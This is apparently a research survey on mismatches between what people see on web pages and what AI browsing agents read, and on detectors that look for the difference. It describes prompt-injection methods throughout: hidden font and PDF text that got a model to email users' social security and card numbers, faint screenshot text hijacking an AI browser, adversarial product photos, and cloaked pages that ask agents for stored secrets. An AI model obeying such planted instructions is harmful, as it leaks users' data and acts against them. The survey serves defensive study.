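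In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had permission to send email from the user's account, and the hidden text contained a request to forward personal details from the conversation. There were 60 tests for each type of detail. When the request was blunt, the model forwarded names in half of the tests, but never social security or credit card numbers. When the request sounded like something the user might want, it forwarded names in 91.67% of tests, social security numbers in 20% and card numbers in 30%. In the paper's regression, only the sensitivity of the data had a statistically clear effect, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences between the two kinds of request.

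These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Xiong and colleagues also ran their fonts through 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them. This isn't surprising, since antivirus software looks mainly for malicious programs, and a font with misleading drawings doesn't contain one.

More recent tests on PDFs show that the gap persists. A PDF can store one set of information for drawing a character and another for copying or searching it. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* identified 25 ways the displayed and extracted text can differ, at least nine of them involving fonts. In tests in spring 2026, each of seven commercial AI services was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but most of the successful ones worked at least eight times.

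One web chat product appeared to keep hidden text in short PDFs from reaching its model by reading the files as images. In longer PDFs, the hidden text did reach the model, probably because the product had switched to text extraction. Users had no obvious way to tell whether the model was reading images or extracted text.

### Words in pictures and drawings

Words that a script draws on a canvas exist only as pixels, like the "Sale ends Sunday" across the teapot's photo. A canvas is a blank rectangle that web developers use for charts, games and previews. If the shop lets customers preview their name engraved on the teapot, the DOM may contain the canvas but not the name. A text extractor misses both the sale notice and the name. The photo's alternative text might repeat the notice, but the shop writes it separately, so it can be missing, out of date or wrong.

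To read such words, an agent or scanner needs text recognition or a model that accepts images. The letters must also still be large enough when the image reaches the model. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested how well seven models read random five-character codes, printed in ten sizes on backgrounds of four sizes. On the smallest background, 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read capitals of six pixels or less about half the time. Capitals in ordinary web text are about 11 pixels high, so letter size should rarely be a problem in a screenshot of one browser window.

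Large images are harder to read because some services shrink them before the model receives them. Newer Claude models accept at most 2,576 pixels on the long side. Suppose a scanner captures the whole teapot page as one picture, 1,280 pixels wide and 8,000 tall. The service would shrink it to about 32% of its height and width, leaving the 11-pixel capitals about 3.5 pixels high, smaller than any size Vohra and Xu tested. At their default setting, the two OpenAI models in the study would receive the same picture at full size, so they could read different text from it than a Claude model would.

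Models don't always admit that they can't make something out. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos. When a detail had been lost, Claude and Gemini models said about half the time that they couldn't tell. Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. On the printed codes, by contrast, the models rarely claimed to have read text that was far too small, and none read such a code correctly.

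### Text that people can read and models can't

*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that leading models read clean text almost perfectly but did much worse when the characters were cut up or overlapping, though people could still read them easily. The pattern held for both Chinese and alphabetic scripts.

A more recent test, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), used a font that draws two phrases in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six models tried to read 300 such images at two sizes. The table gives the share of phrases they got exactly right. The models' ranges include runs in which the prompt explained the two layers and how to read each.

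| Reader and image size | Outlined phrase | Shaded phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Models, 512 × 512 pixels | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% |
| People, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 93.7–100% |

The models could read the shaded letters once shrinking the images had removed the outlines. At full size, the sharp outlines seem to have kept the models from reading the shading, even when the researchers told them to ignore the outlines. An agent that works from screenshots could therefore miss a sentence that a shopper reads easily, and read a different one in the same place. The study tested only one style of lettering, and its ten participants had unlimited time and could view the images from any distance.

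### Faint text that models can read

The opposite mismatch is more useful to an attacker. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, described a weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users screenshot a page and ask its assistant about it. They put instructions on a page in lettering so faint that people would be unlikely to notice it. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant read the instructions and followed them, using the browser's tools.

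Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Brave's own assistant, Leo, was among the eleven that failed LayerX's test. They reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. They demonstrated the problem but gave no success rate. Because Comet's code isn't public, they could only guess that it used text recognition. A scanner that searched the page's text would have missed the instructions if they were part of an image.

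No single level of contrast separates text that a model can read from text that it can't. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) found that models went from misreading a word to reading it over a fairly narrow range of contrast, but that range differed between models and font sizes. Making misleading words harder to see doesn't necessarily reduce their effect on a model. *QuISE* (2026) took 600 images containing misleading words and changed either the words' appearance, for example by blurring or fading them, or their meaning. In the two small open models tested, the words' meaning mattered more than their appearance.

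The best evidence on what people notice comes from phone apps. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) altered 13 apps to lure AI agents into pressing a harmless decoy button. For agents that use screenshots, they relied on faint text and the part of the display around the front camera. A phone's screenshot can include pixels that the camera hardware covers, so the agent receives something the owner can't fully see.

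Across 546 tasks, five agents and three models, agents using the altered apps pressed the decoy 67.2% of the time on average. That average includes three agents that read only text. AppAgent, the only one that relied on screenshots alone, pressed it in 56% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task. The altered app stayed the same whatever the user asked for.

Li and colleagues showed screenshots to 186 people and had nine others use an app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the faint text unprompted. When the researchers told the 186 where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could make it out only after zooming in or turning up the brightness. The remaining two-fifths could apparently see it without doing either.

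This makes it hard to say whether the text belongs in a person's view of the page. If that view includes everything a person could read, it included the text for only some participants. None of them noticed it, because people don't usually check the top edge of an app for faint text. A user watching an agent work is unlikely to notice it either.

Li and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the faint text, perhaps because those models compress images more heavily. They suggest blurring or shrinking screenshots as a defence, but warn that doing so too aggressively could stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. It could also hide small print that a shopper needs, such as a delivery charge.

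### Pictures altered to steer an agent

An attacker can also influence a screenshot agent by slightly altering an ordinary picture, without adding any words. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker controls one image on a page, as a seller controls a product photo. They tested the attack on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and in a simulated shop. They swapped in the altered images within their own browser, so the images never reached the real sites.

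The agents received a screenshot and a list of labelled elements and had to choose one. Han and colleagues kept only the tasks in which the agent, given the original picture, had chosen some other item. With the altered picture, the agents clicked the attacker's item in an average of 91.9% of 2,250 tasks, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. One agent, SeeAct, usually went on to complete the purchase or booking. In a separate test, the success rate was 62.8% when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%.

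In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered an area about the size of a small advertisement in saved screenshots from 137 websites. In 163 tasks, they tried to make an AI agent name an action they had chosen. SeeAct named that action in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases, depending on its model, and also picked the matching button or link in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases. The altered screenshots misled a second agent, OpenClaw, 98.5% of the time.

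Both teams had full access to the workings of the small, openly available models they attacked. This matters because an attack built for one model may not work on another. When Han and colleagues tried their pictures on close relatives of the original model, 81.2% to 93.5% of the attacks still worked, but on unrelated models only 4.5% to 23.8% did. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited against closed commercial models. Faint text doesn't have this weakness, since any model that can make out the letters receives the same words.

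The evidence that people would overlook these pictures is also weaker than the evidence for faint text. Han and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change, but that doesn't show whether a shopper would notice. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one altered by their method and one by an older method, and asked which looked malicious. Their paper reports that participants chose the new method's picture only eight times, but the votes in its table add up to 22 out of 300. Although both numbers are low, several of the older methods put visible text or a pop-up on the page, so the comparison shows only that the new pictures look less suspicious than the older ones.

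Defining a view as a set of words, pictures and controls also works less well for altered pictures. The shopper and the agent both receive a photo of a teapot with no hidden sentence in it, but the agent's model processes the pixels differently from a person. A scanner could save the right screenshot, run text recognition on it and find no text.

A screenshot is still closer than extracted text to what a person sees. It would have shown an assistant the command on LayerX's page, and it includes the sale notice on the teapot's photo. But from the same pixels, a model can read words that a person overlooks or miss words that a person can read.

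## Pages served differently to scanners, agents and people

A server may send different files to a scanner and an agent, so the scanner can render its page perfectly and still miss what the agent reads. The site can choose which files to send based on details that identify the visitor, the v in the formula for a view. These include the network address, which gives a rough location, and the user agent, a line of text in which a browser or bot gives its name. Because the site can make this choice before any rendering begins, a better renderer would not fix the problem.

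### Cloaking in search

Cloaking means sending different visitors different responses to deceive. Google bans sites from showing different content to users and search engines in order to manipulate rankings and mislead people. In one of its examples, the search engine gets a page about travel destinations and visitors get one about discount drugs. In another, a site adds keywords only when the user agent belongs to a search engine. Google also warns that hackers often cloak their changes to a site, which makes the break-in harder for the owner to notice.

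Google's general definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Google's cloaking rule still mentions only users and search engines, so it doesn't obviously cover a site that deceives another company's AI agent.

Nobody can reliably detect cloaking from a single copy of a page, as Baoning Wu of Lehigh University pointed out in a talk summarised in *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006). An investigator needs at least two copies, one fetched as a browser and one as a crawler.

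### Cloaking against security crawlers

Criminals also use cloaking to get harmful pages past the crawlers that look for them. The most detailed account, now ten years old, is *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), in which Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues analysed ten cloaking programs sold on underground forums for $167 to $13,188. Several came with lists of crawlers' network addresses. One list, which cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day, held 54,166 addresses, mostly those of search engines. Another covered more than 51 million, including the addresses of 30 security companies. Two programs sent the harmless page to anyone who came back within 24 hours, so a scanner that returned from the same address in that time would not see the harmful page.

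The researchers then built a detector that visited each page three times with each of 11 combinations of browser, claimed identity and network, and compared the results. On labeled pages, it caught 82% of the cloaked ones and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others. Among 135,577 new addresses, it found cloaking in 11.7% of search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of advertisements for health products and mobile apps.

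If the error rates carried over to the new addresses, the true share p follows from

0.82p + 0.009(1 − p) = share flagged

which gives about 13% for the search results and leaves the advertisements at 4.9%. Neither figure describes the web as a whole, because the researchers chose subjects that attract fraud. Earlier work that they cite found cloaked results in only 2.2% of searches for trending terms, but in 61% of the results for very specific drug searches.

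Phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords, use cloaking too. *PhishParrot* (2025), by Nakano, Koide and Chiba, presents a crawler that changes its apparent identity to suit each suspicious address. It cites an analysis that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to build such sites. It also cites a study of 112,005 phishing sites, in which the share using cloaking rose from 23.3% to 33.7% over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. These shares are lower than the figure for kits partly because the study counted only cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser. Some buyers may also never switch on the cloaking in their kits.

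### Cloaking aimed at agents

A cloaked phishing site shows scanners a harmless page and people a harmful one. When the target is an agent, the site shows people the harmless page too, so a user who opens the address to check on the agent finds nothing wrong.

Websites can often recognise agents because many announce themselves, run on the same few automation tools, or connect from data centres rather than homes. In experiments between January and May 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues could tell all six agents they tested from human visitors and from one another (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Their human traffic came from their own computers, so a website with more varied visitors would probably make more mistakes.

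*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a test of an attack that serves agents different content from what people see. On one internal website, people got a page of software documentation, while visitors that a script identified as agents got a request to prove their identity with a secret stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski sent one coding tool, Cursor, to the site, running in turn on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded in all cases, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

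A test this small shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. If each model had one trial, an attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three trials about once in every 20 tests. The test also had no uncloaked version for comparison, and the models might have revealed the secret just as often if everyone had received the same page. Cloaking adds concealment, but Zychlinski reports no attempt to find the harmful page with a scanner. The test site was also internal, so it didn't have to distinguish agents from a large number of real visitors.

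The Hacker News (2025) reported similar tests by the AI security company SPLX, whose pages checked the user agent and sent altered content to the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity. SPLX argues that a single such rule could shape what millions of users read. However, SPLX ran the tests on its own pages, so the results don't show how many real sites do this.

Zychlinski called for large crawls to find out how often sites already cloak against agents. No published count had been found by early December 2026. The lack of a count is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because cloaking is hard to count. Suppose one page in 10,000 cloaks. Out of a million pages, a detector with the error rates that Invernizzi and colleagues measured would find 82 of the 100 cloaked ones and wrongly flag about 9,000 others. Somebody would then have to check every flagged page.

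### Ordinary variation between visitors

Many of those false alarms would come from sites that vary their pages for ordinary reasons. The teapot shop could do so in at least five ways.

| Reason | What the shop does | Effect on a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Location | adds a delivery charge for visitors from islands | a scanner on the mainland never gets the charge |
| Login | adds "You bought this in March" for a returning customer | a scanner without an account never gets the line |
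| Device | leaves the size chart out of the phone version | a scanner posing as a phone misses the chart |
| Experiment | offers free gift wrap to a random half of visitors | the scanner and the agent may land in different halves |
| Defence against bots | sends a "checking your browser" page to visitors that look automated | the scanner may get no shop page at all |

Waiting pages affect researchers as well as scanners. Invernizzi and colleagues traced some of their false alarms to these pages. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of crawlers on 2,000 websites, cites evidence that automated crawls differ systematically from real people's browsing and that common automation tools change what sites send.

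Some defences are deceptive. *Whose Agent Are You?* notes that websites may give misleading content to bots they detect. Fayolle and colleagues describe AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare product that leads suspected bots into AI-generated decoy pages to waste their time and computing power. A shopper's agent could end up there by mistake. The site would then have deceived the agent to protect itself from scrapers, not to turn the agent against the shopper.

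A program can't read the site owner's purpose from two copies of a page, but it can measure whether they differ more than usual. Invernizzi and colleagues fetched each page three times under the same identity to learn how much it changed by itself. They then compared this with the difference between identities. For pictures, the difference between two fetches is

1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

where E₁ and E₂ are the sets of pictures in each. Say the teapot page has ten pictures, one of which is a rotating banner. Two visits by the same browser share nine pictures out of 11 in total, a difference of 0.18. If a visit by a search crawler and one by a shopper share only four out of 16, the difference is 0.75, about four times what the banner explains. The detector combined many such measures, covering text, layout, screenshots and network requests, and learned from labelled examples how much difference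 was suspicious.

Comparing the two versions works best when they are very different. Invernizzi and colleagues accepted that a small added button might escape notice, but reasoned that it would also attract fewer clicks. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents, because an agent may read the whole page. One extra sentence could be enough to redirect it, while barely changing any of these measures.

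### Publishers with a separate edition for AI

Some publishers openly give AI systems a different version of a page. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) repeatedly requested the same health article from *TIME* magazine's site, changing only the user agent. The site returned the full page, about 303 kilobytes, to the user agents of Chrome, Safari and Google's crawler. It returned about 13 kilobytes of plain text with simple formatting marks to those of Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers and the crawler that feeds ChatGPT's search. It refused requests that used the user agents of two other OpenAI bots.

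The AI version of a list of inventions on *TIME*'s site contained a block of questions and answers about Ally Bank, labelled as sponsored, that did not appear in the version for people. According to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), *TIME* began selling these advertisements on July 28 and lets in about 70 agents. Perplexity, which licenses *TIME*'s articles, called the advertisements deceptive. *TIME*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, replied that they are the most transparent way to present the information to a crawler.

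The label supports Howard's case, at least for the crawler. A person who later asks a chatbot about banks learns that the answer drew on an advertisement only if the chatbot passes the label on. Whatever *TIME*'s motives, the advertisement fits the definition of a gap, because the agent reads it and the person can't see it. But the gap is easy to check. Schmalbach got the AI version by giving a bot's name from his own computer, so the site apparently didn't verify the name. Because he didn't use a real bot, his test can't rule out that real bots get something else.

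Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* that People Inc., another publisher, is building separate data feeds for AI agents. The feeds contain cleaner article text, bylines and publishing details. A separate feed is easier to audit than a page that changes with the visitor, because a scanner with access can request the feed directly.

### Why archives miss the difference

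An archive such as Common Crawl stores the page its own crawler received. If a site shows its instructions only to one company's agent, the archive stores the ordinary page, and a survey of the archive misses the instructions. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues has this limit. Their later visits in Chrome don't remove it, because those visits covered only pages where an earlier scan had found an instruction.

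The opposite error can also occur if a site treats the archive's crawler as an AI bot and sends it the AI edition. The survey would then include text that no person receives, with no copy of the human page for comparison. A larger archive doesn't solve either problem because it adds pages without adding copies of them fetched under another identity.

### Disguise and honest identification

*PhishParrot* tries to solve this problem with a crawler that looks like an ordinary visitor. This suits phishing, where the site shows the harmful page to people. It fails against a site that targets agents, because a scanner that looks like a person gets the harmless page. To find the harmful page, the scanner has to look like an agent. Zychlinski proposes something close to this, a decoy agent that raises an alarm when a site tries to make it send data it shouldn't.

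Comparing the pages served to several identities covers both cases but requires many more visits. Invernizzi and colleagues visited every address 33 times, three times with each of 11 identities. They found that a smaller set of desktop, mobile and search-crawler identities could still work, though it missed more. They also suggested using real visitors as the second identity. A search engine could attach to each link a short summary of the page its crawler received, and the user's browser could warn the user if the page it received was very different. News pages would set off false warnings whenever the summary was out of date. Alternatively, browsers could send the search engine a summary of the page they received, and the search engine would compare it with its crawler's copy. This raises privacy problems, and dishonest users could send false summaries.

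Zychlinski also recommends that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human traffic, which conflicts with what many website owners want. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that a new coalition is taking the issue of agent identity to the IETF, which sets internet standards. If sites can reliably identify agents, they can admit some, limit others and block those that misbehave.

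Agents have reasons not to identify themselves even where nobody is attacking them. United Airlines has barred AI agents from buying tickets (Rijo, 2026, *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks*), so an agent that identifies itself there risks being turned away. Perplexity declined to use a user agent that would have let Amazon identify and block its shopping assistant (Ropes & Gray, 2026, *Tool or Intruder*). Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, which a US appeals court lifted on August 4, 2026. The judges treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*). They were interpreting a law against hacking, so the ruling doesn't settle whether agents should identify themselves.

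Disguising an agent to avoid cloaking seems not worth the drawbacks at present. Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth features often made agents easier to detect. An attacker who looks closely may therefore still detect a disguised agent, while an honest site that relies on the agent's stated name can no longer set rules for it.

When an agent identifies itself honestly, attackers can tell which visitors to target, but the agent's maker can counter this by sending scanners under the same name and from the same network. A site that wanted to deceive the agent would then risk showing the harmful page to a scanner. Outsiders could copy the name but not the network addresses, so the maker would have to run these checks or authorise someone else to. The scanners would also need to resemble the agent's ordinary users. Rijo describes a coded user number that lets a site single out one account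 behind a shared agent, so sites could soon recognise a scanner that always used the same number.

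## How well detectors work on text, markup and screenshots

A scanner that receives the same page as an agent still has to recognise any injected instruction in it. Its chances of doing so depend partly on whether it reads the page as text, markup or a screenshot, because it can detect only what its input contains.

### Four kinds of input

A text detector takes only words, such as a comment, an email or the output of a text extractor. An HTML detector also gets the tags, attributes and comments around the words. A screenshot detector gets pixels, and either runs text recognition on them or gives them to a model that accepts images.

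The fourth kind of detector uses two views of the same page. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a model that receives the user's request and considers a screenshot together with HTML cut down to the tags that display text. Murray's PhantomLint compares two views and treats a mismatch as evidence.

The simplest way to build a detector is to ask a language model whether the input contains an attack. Developers can also train a smaller model on labelled examples. In an older method, known-answer detection, they instruct a model to repeat a secret random word and ignore the text that follows, then add the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it probably followed an instruction in that text instead.

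Two figures describe the results: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs it flags. Many papers also give an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how common attacks are in the test, so an F1 score from a test in which half the pages are attacks doesn't apply to ordinary browsing.

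### Snippets and screenshots in WAInjectBench

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, first released in October 2025, tests twelve detectors, six for text and six for images. One detector in each group combines the other five and flags an input if any of them does. The text test has 991 malicious and 2,707 benign snippets. The image test has 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images, most of them screenshots.

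| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given text | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| Five text detectors combined | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, given images | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Five image detectors combined | 49.8% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o was the best single detector in both groups. Known-answer detection caught nothing.

The text detectors mostly relied on finding a command. Of the 601 malicious snippets with an explicit instruction, the combined detector caught 48%. Of the 390 without one, it caught 4%. The researchers also rewrote a set of malicious comments to keep the aim but drop the commands, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. (The main test gives 60.7% for the original comments, so the starting point is uncertain.)

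Training a detector on one type of attack didn't help it much with others. A text classifier trained on malicious comments caught 90% of such comments and none of the other attacks.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and several of the other models from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to current detectors. The comparison between text and images is more useful because GPT-4o was tested on both.

### Pop-ups and nearly transparent forms

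The largest difference came from 216 pop-up windows, each with a misleading instruction and something to click. All five text detectors caught less than 1% of them. GPT-4o caught 0.9% from the text and 75.5% from screenshots.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to extra wording that obscured the instruction. It is also easy to notice a window lying over the page in a screenshot, while a request to press "OK" in a snippet could come from any cookie notice.

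The snippet was part of the problem, though. In *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-4o text detector caught 34.7% of the pop-ups when given whole pages. The table compares the two studies.

| What the attack adds | Snippet | Screenshot, first study | Whole page as text | Screenshot, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 0.9% | 75.5% | 34.7% | 75.5% |
| Nearly transparent form field | 91.9% | 77.6% | 98.2% | 15.3% |
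| Comment or bug report | 60.7% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 92.9% |
| Tiny changes to pixels | not tested | 0% | 88.6% | 0.1% |

Unlike the pop-up, the form field asking for personal details is so faint that it barely changes the screenshot. GPT-4o caught 98.2% of these pages from text but only 15.3% from screenshots. The first study's screenshot figure is much higher, probably because it included only fields with explicit instructions. The 91.9% for snippets also covers only such fields.

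The pixel changes are invisible in a screenshot, but a detector that receives the page's code can find the script that makes them.

One attack alters a product photo so that captioning software writes a misleading description of it. Across 298 such photos, GPT-4o flagged 38 of the captions but only nine of the photos. An agent that receives machine-written captions therefore needs a check on the captions, which aren't in the page source.

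### Two detectors that take HTML

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector from Perplexity that takes a page's full HTML. It splits long pages into chunks and runs a fine-tuned version of Qwen3, an open model, on each. One positive chunk is enough to block the page, and the agent gets a placeholder instead. The placeholder omits the details of the attack so that the agent can't fall for it while explaining it to the user.

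On a test set of 3,680 pages, with generated attacks in realistic HTML, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks and scored an F1 of 0.904. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, but the other reported results imply about 1.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general model, scored an F1 of 0.863 but declined to classify between 419 and 669 of the pages. It took 23 to 36 seconds per page, compared with less than a second for BrowseSafe.

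Zhang and colleagues added harmless material that resembles an attack, such as hidden accessibility text and security tokens in hidden form fields. The average accuracy of more than 20 models fell from 90.2% on pages without this material to 81.2% on pages with three pieces of it. The difficulty is realistic because ordinary sites are full of such material.

The models detected attacks in comments, attributes and hidden fields better than attacks written into visible paragraphs. Position also affected BrowseSafe's performance. Its F1 fell to 0.788 on positions left out of its training, but only to 0.863 when whole types of attack were left out.

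WebSentinel, the detector by Wang and colleagues, first extracts the kinds of HTML content that attackers have used before, such as forms, comments, pop-ups and duplicated elements. GPT-4o then judges each part against the rest of the page. A second card-number field, for example, is suspicious if the page already has one. Before GPT-4o runs, the software removes menus, scripts and other bulky material, which shortens the input to about one eleventh of its length.

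Without the context, the share of missed attacks on the form-field pages rose from 1.2% to 49.7%, and false alarms on a set of clean pages rose from 1.3% to 54.8%.

WebSentinel caught about 99% of the attacks across 3,698 attacked pages and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 1,252 clean pages. On the same pages, BrowseSafe caught 92.9% of the malicious comments, but only 25.7% of the malicious form fields and 13.4% of the malicious pop-ups.

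The comparison favours WebSentinel because its developers wrote the extraction rules with these five attacks in mind, and some of the rules match the markup that Reddit and GitLab use for comments. None of the clean pages contained a duplicated element or a script that repaints pixels, so the test doesn't measure how often WebSentinel would flag harmless uses of either. For example, a shop might use a script that repaints pixels to draw a customer's name on a picture of a teapot.

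Wang and colleagues also let an automated attacker revise its text up to 20 times. WebSentinel's miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%, and the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 6% because the text that got past the checks was less harmful. These results are encouraging, but 20 revisions is few for an attacker.

### A screenshot detector without a large model

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, try to avoid the cost of running a large model on every screenshot. Their detector has two parts. The first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the picture:

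φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²

where g is the change in brightness at each pixel. Busy pages have high scores. The two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000 and the two malicious ones 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard treats anything below 4,450 as suspicious.

The second part runs text recognition twice, once on the screenshot and once on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted to bring out faint text. It then searches the recognized text for patterns such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link.

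On 2,185 malicious and 948 benign images, based on those in *WAInjectBench*, SnapGuard had an average detection rate of 66%, a false-alarm rate of 9% and an F1 of 0.75. GPT-4o detected 55% with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image and GPT-4o took 14.5.

SnapGuard has the higher F1, but its false alarms are a serious drawback. Its 9% false alarm rate is the average of 4% for individual pictures and 14% for screenshots, and an agent that works from screenshots would face the 14%. A harmless page with a few words on a white background might well score low on edges and be flagged as malicious. A user whose agent opens dozens of pages a day might find GPT-4o's slower answers less of a nuisance than these false alarms.

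### One page in four forms

The newest results come from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to BrowseSafe. The newer dataset has 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an attacked page and a clean copy. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a real page that a production browsing agent had opened. Every page exists as HTML, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

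The next table gives detection and false-alarm rates on the 9,175 test pairs. The detection rates are calculated from the published figures as 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-alarm rate, which works because half of the test pages are clean. BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, that the researchers trained on other pages from the benchmark.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
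|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% / 1.4% | 93.8% / 7.4% | 91.9% / 5.8% | 92.8% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% / 14.3% | 96.7% / 15.1% | 96.1% / 13.8% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% / 4.0% | 77.6% / 3.8% | 77.4% / 4.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.2% / 45.9% | 88.0% / 33.3% | 90.1% / 26.4% | 83.2% / 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 94.8% / 48.4% | 72.2% / 28.8% | 90.0% / 39.5% | 25.0% / 6.7% |

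Current models catch far more attacks than GPT-4o did in the earlier benchmark, but the strongest of them still flags about one clean page in seven. BrowseSafe-Guard does much better, partly because it was trained on pairs of attacked pages and their clean copies. The training penalises it unless it scores the attacked page higher than the clean copy by a set margin, so it can't rely on which topics or layouts attract attacks. It also has an advantage because its training pages came from the same source as the test pages.

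The form of the page affects detection even when the words are the same. Of the attacks that GPT-OSS 20B detected, 18.5% raised an alarm in only one of the three text forms. Counting an alarm in any form raised its detection rate from 73.7% to 87.7%. This also adds up the false alarms, so the combined false alarm rate is at least 35%, the rate for this model's worst single form.

*BrowseSafe++* can't measure how many attacks a detector misses when the form of the page it reads doesn't contain them. The researchers wanted every injection to appear in all four forms, so they moved any that were missing from one, and dropped the pair after three failed attempts. Yet their counts still list 246 injections in HTML comments and 586 as hidden text, though neither kind should appear in a screenshot. The labels may describe where the injections originally were, or the model that checked the screenshots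 may have made mistakes.

The measured detection rates may also overstate how well the detectors work in real use. Chen and colleagues found their pages with an existing classifier and a set of text patterns, then kept those that got at least four of six votes from three language models. The benchmark therefore excludes any injection that both the classifier and the patterns missed. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voting models and also one of the detectors tested.

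A detector also has to stop the page from reaching the agent, because a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. In about 74% of cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged it when asked separately.

### Removing hidden elements first

Some defences delete hidden text before the agent reads the page. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) includes a filter of this kind in a test system for AI programs that retrieve web documents. The filter removes risky attributes and hidden or off-screen text but keeps visible text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes software inside the browser that checks the computed style of each piece of text, so it can find hidden text even when the rule that hides it is in a separate file.

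The filter has to run before text extraction, since the extracted text no longer shows which words were hidden. It also has to cover many hiding methods. The prototype in *The Cognitive Firewall* concentrates on opacity and font size, and doesn't compute contrast. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, opacity and font size applied to at most 1,378 of the 2,703 hidden instructions in HTML elements, so a filter limited to those two signals would miss about half.

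The evidence that removing hidden text protects browsing agents is mostly indirect. The survey suggests that a thorough filter would delete most of the instructions now on the web. But many of these instructions are crude, and Zhang and colleagues showed that detectors already find hidden attacks more easily than visible ones. The filter also doesn't remove visible malicious comments or pop-ups, and an attacker who knows about it can write visible text instead.

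Filtering out hidden text also breaks ordinary pages. Besides screen-reader text, the filter would delete the teapot shop's collapsed returns policy. An agent asked whether the teapot can be returned might then report that the shop has no returns policy, and the user wouldn't know anything was missing. When a detector raises a false alarm, the user at least knows there is a problem. The filter could keep text that a click would reveal, but then an attacker could put instructions in a collapsed panel.

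### Comparing the screen with the DOM

PhantomLint runs its text-recognition check only on text that resembles one of ten typical phrases. If S is the suspicious text, T all the text in that block and R the words that recognition finds, PhantomLint raises an alarm when

S ∩ (T − R) ≠ ∅

that is, when some of the suspicious words are missing from the picture. Hidden labels and folded menus don't set it off unless they also sound like instructions to an AI.

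Murray tested the detector on 26 made-up documents covering nine hiding methods, including a font that draws every letter as a blank, and it caught them all. It also found the hidden text in all 113 real documents he had collected. It wrongly flagged three of 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. Text recognition had failed on non-English letters in two of those papers and on very small print in the third.

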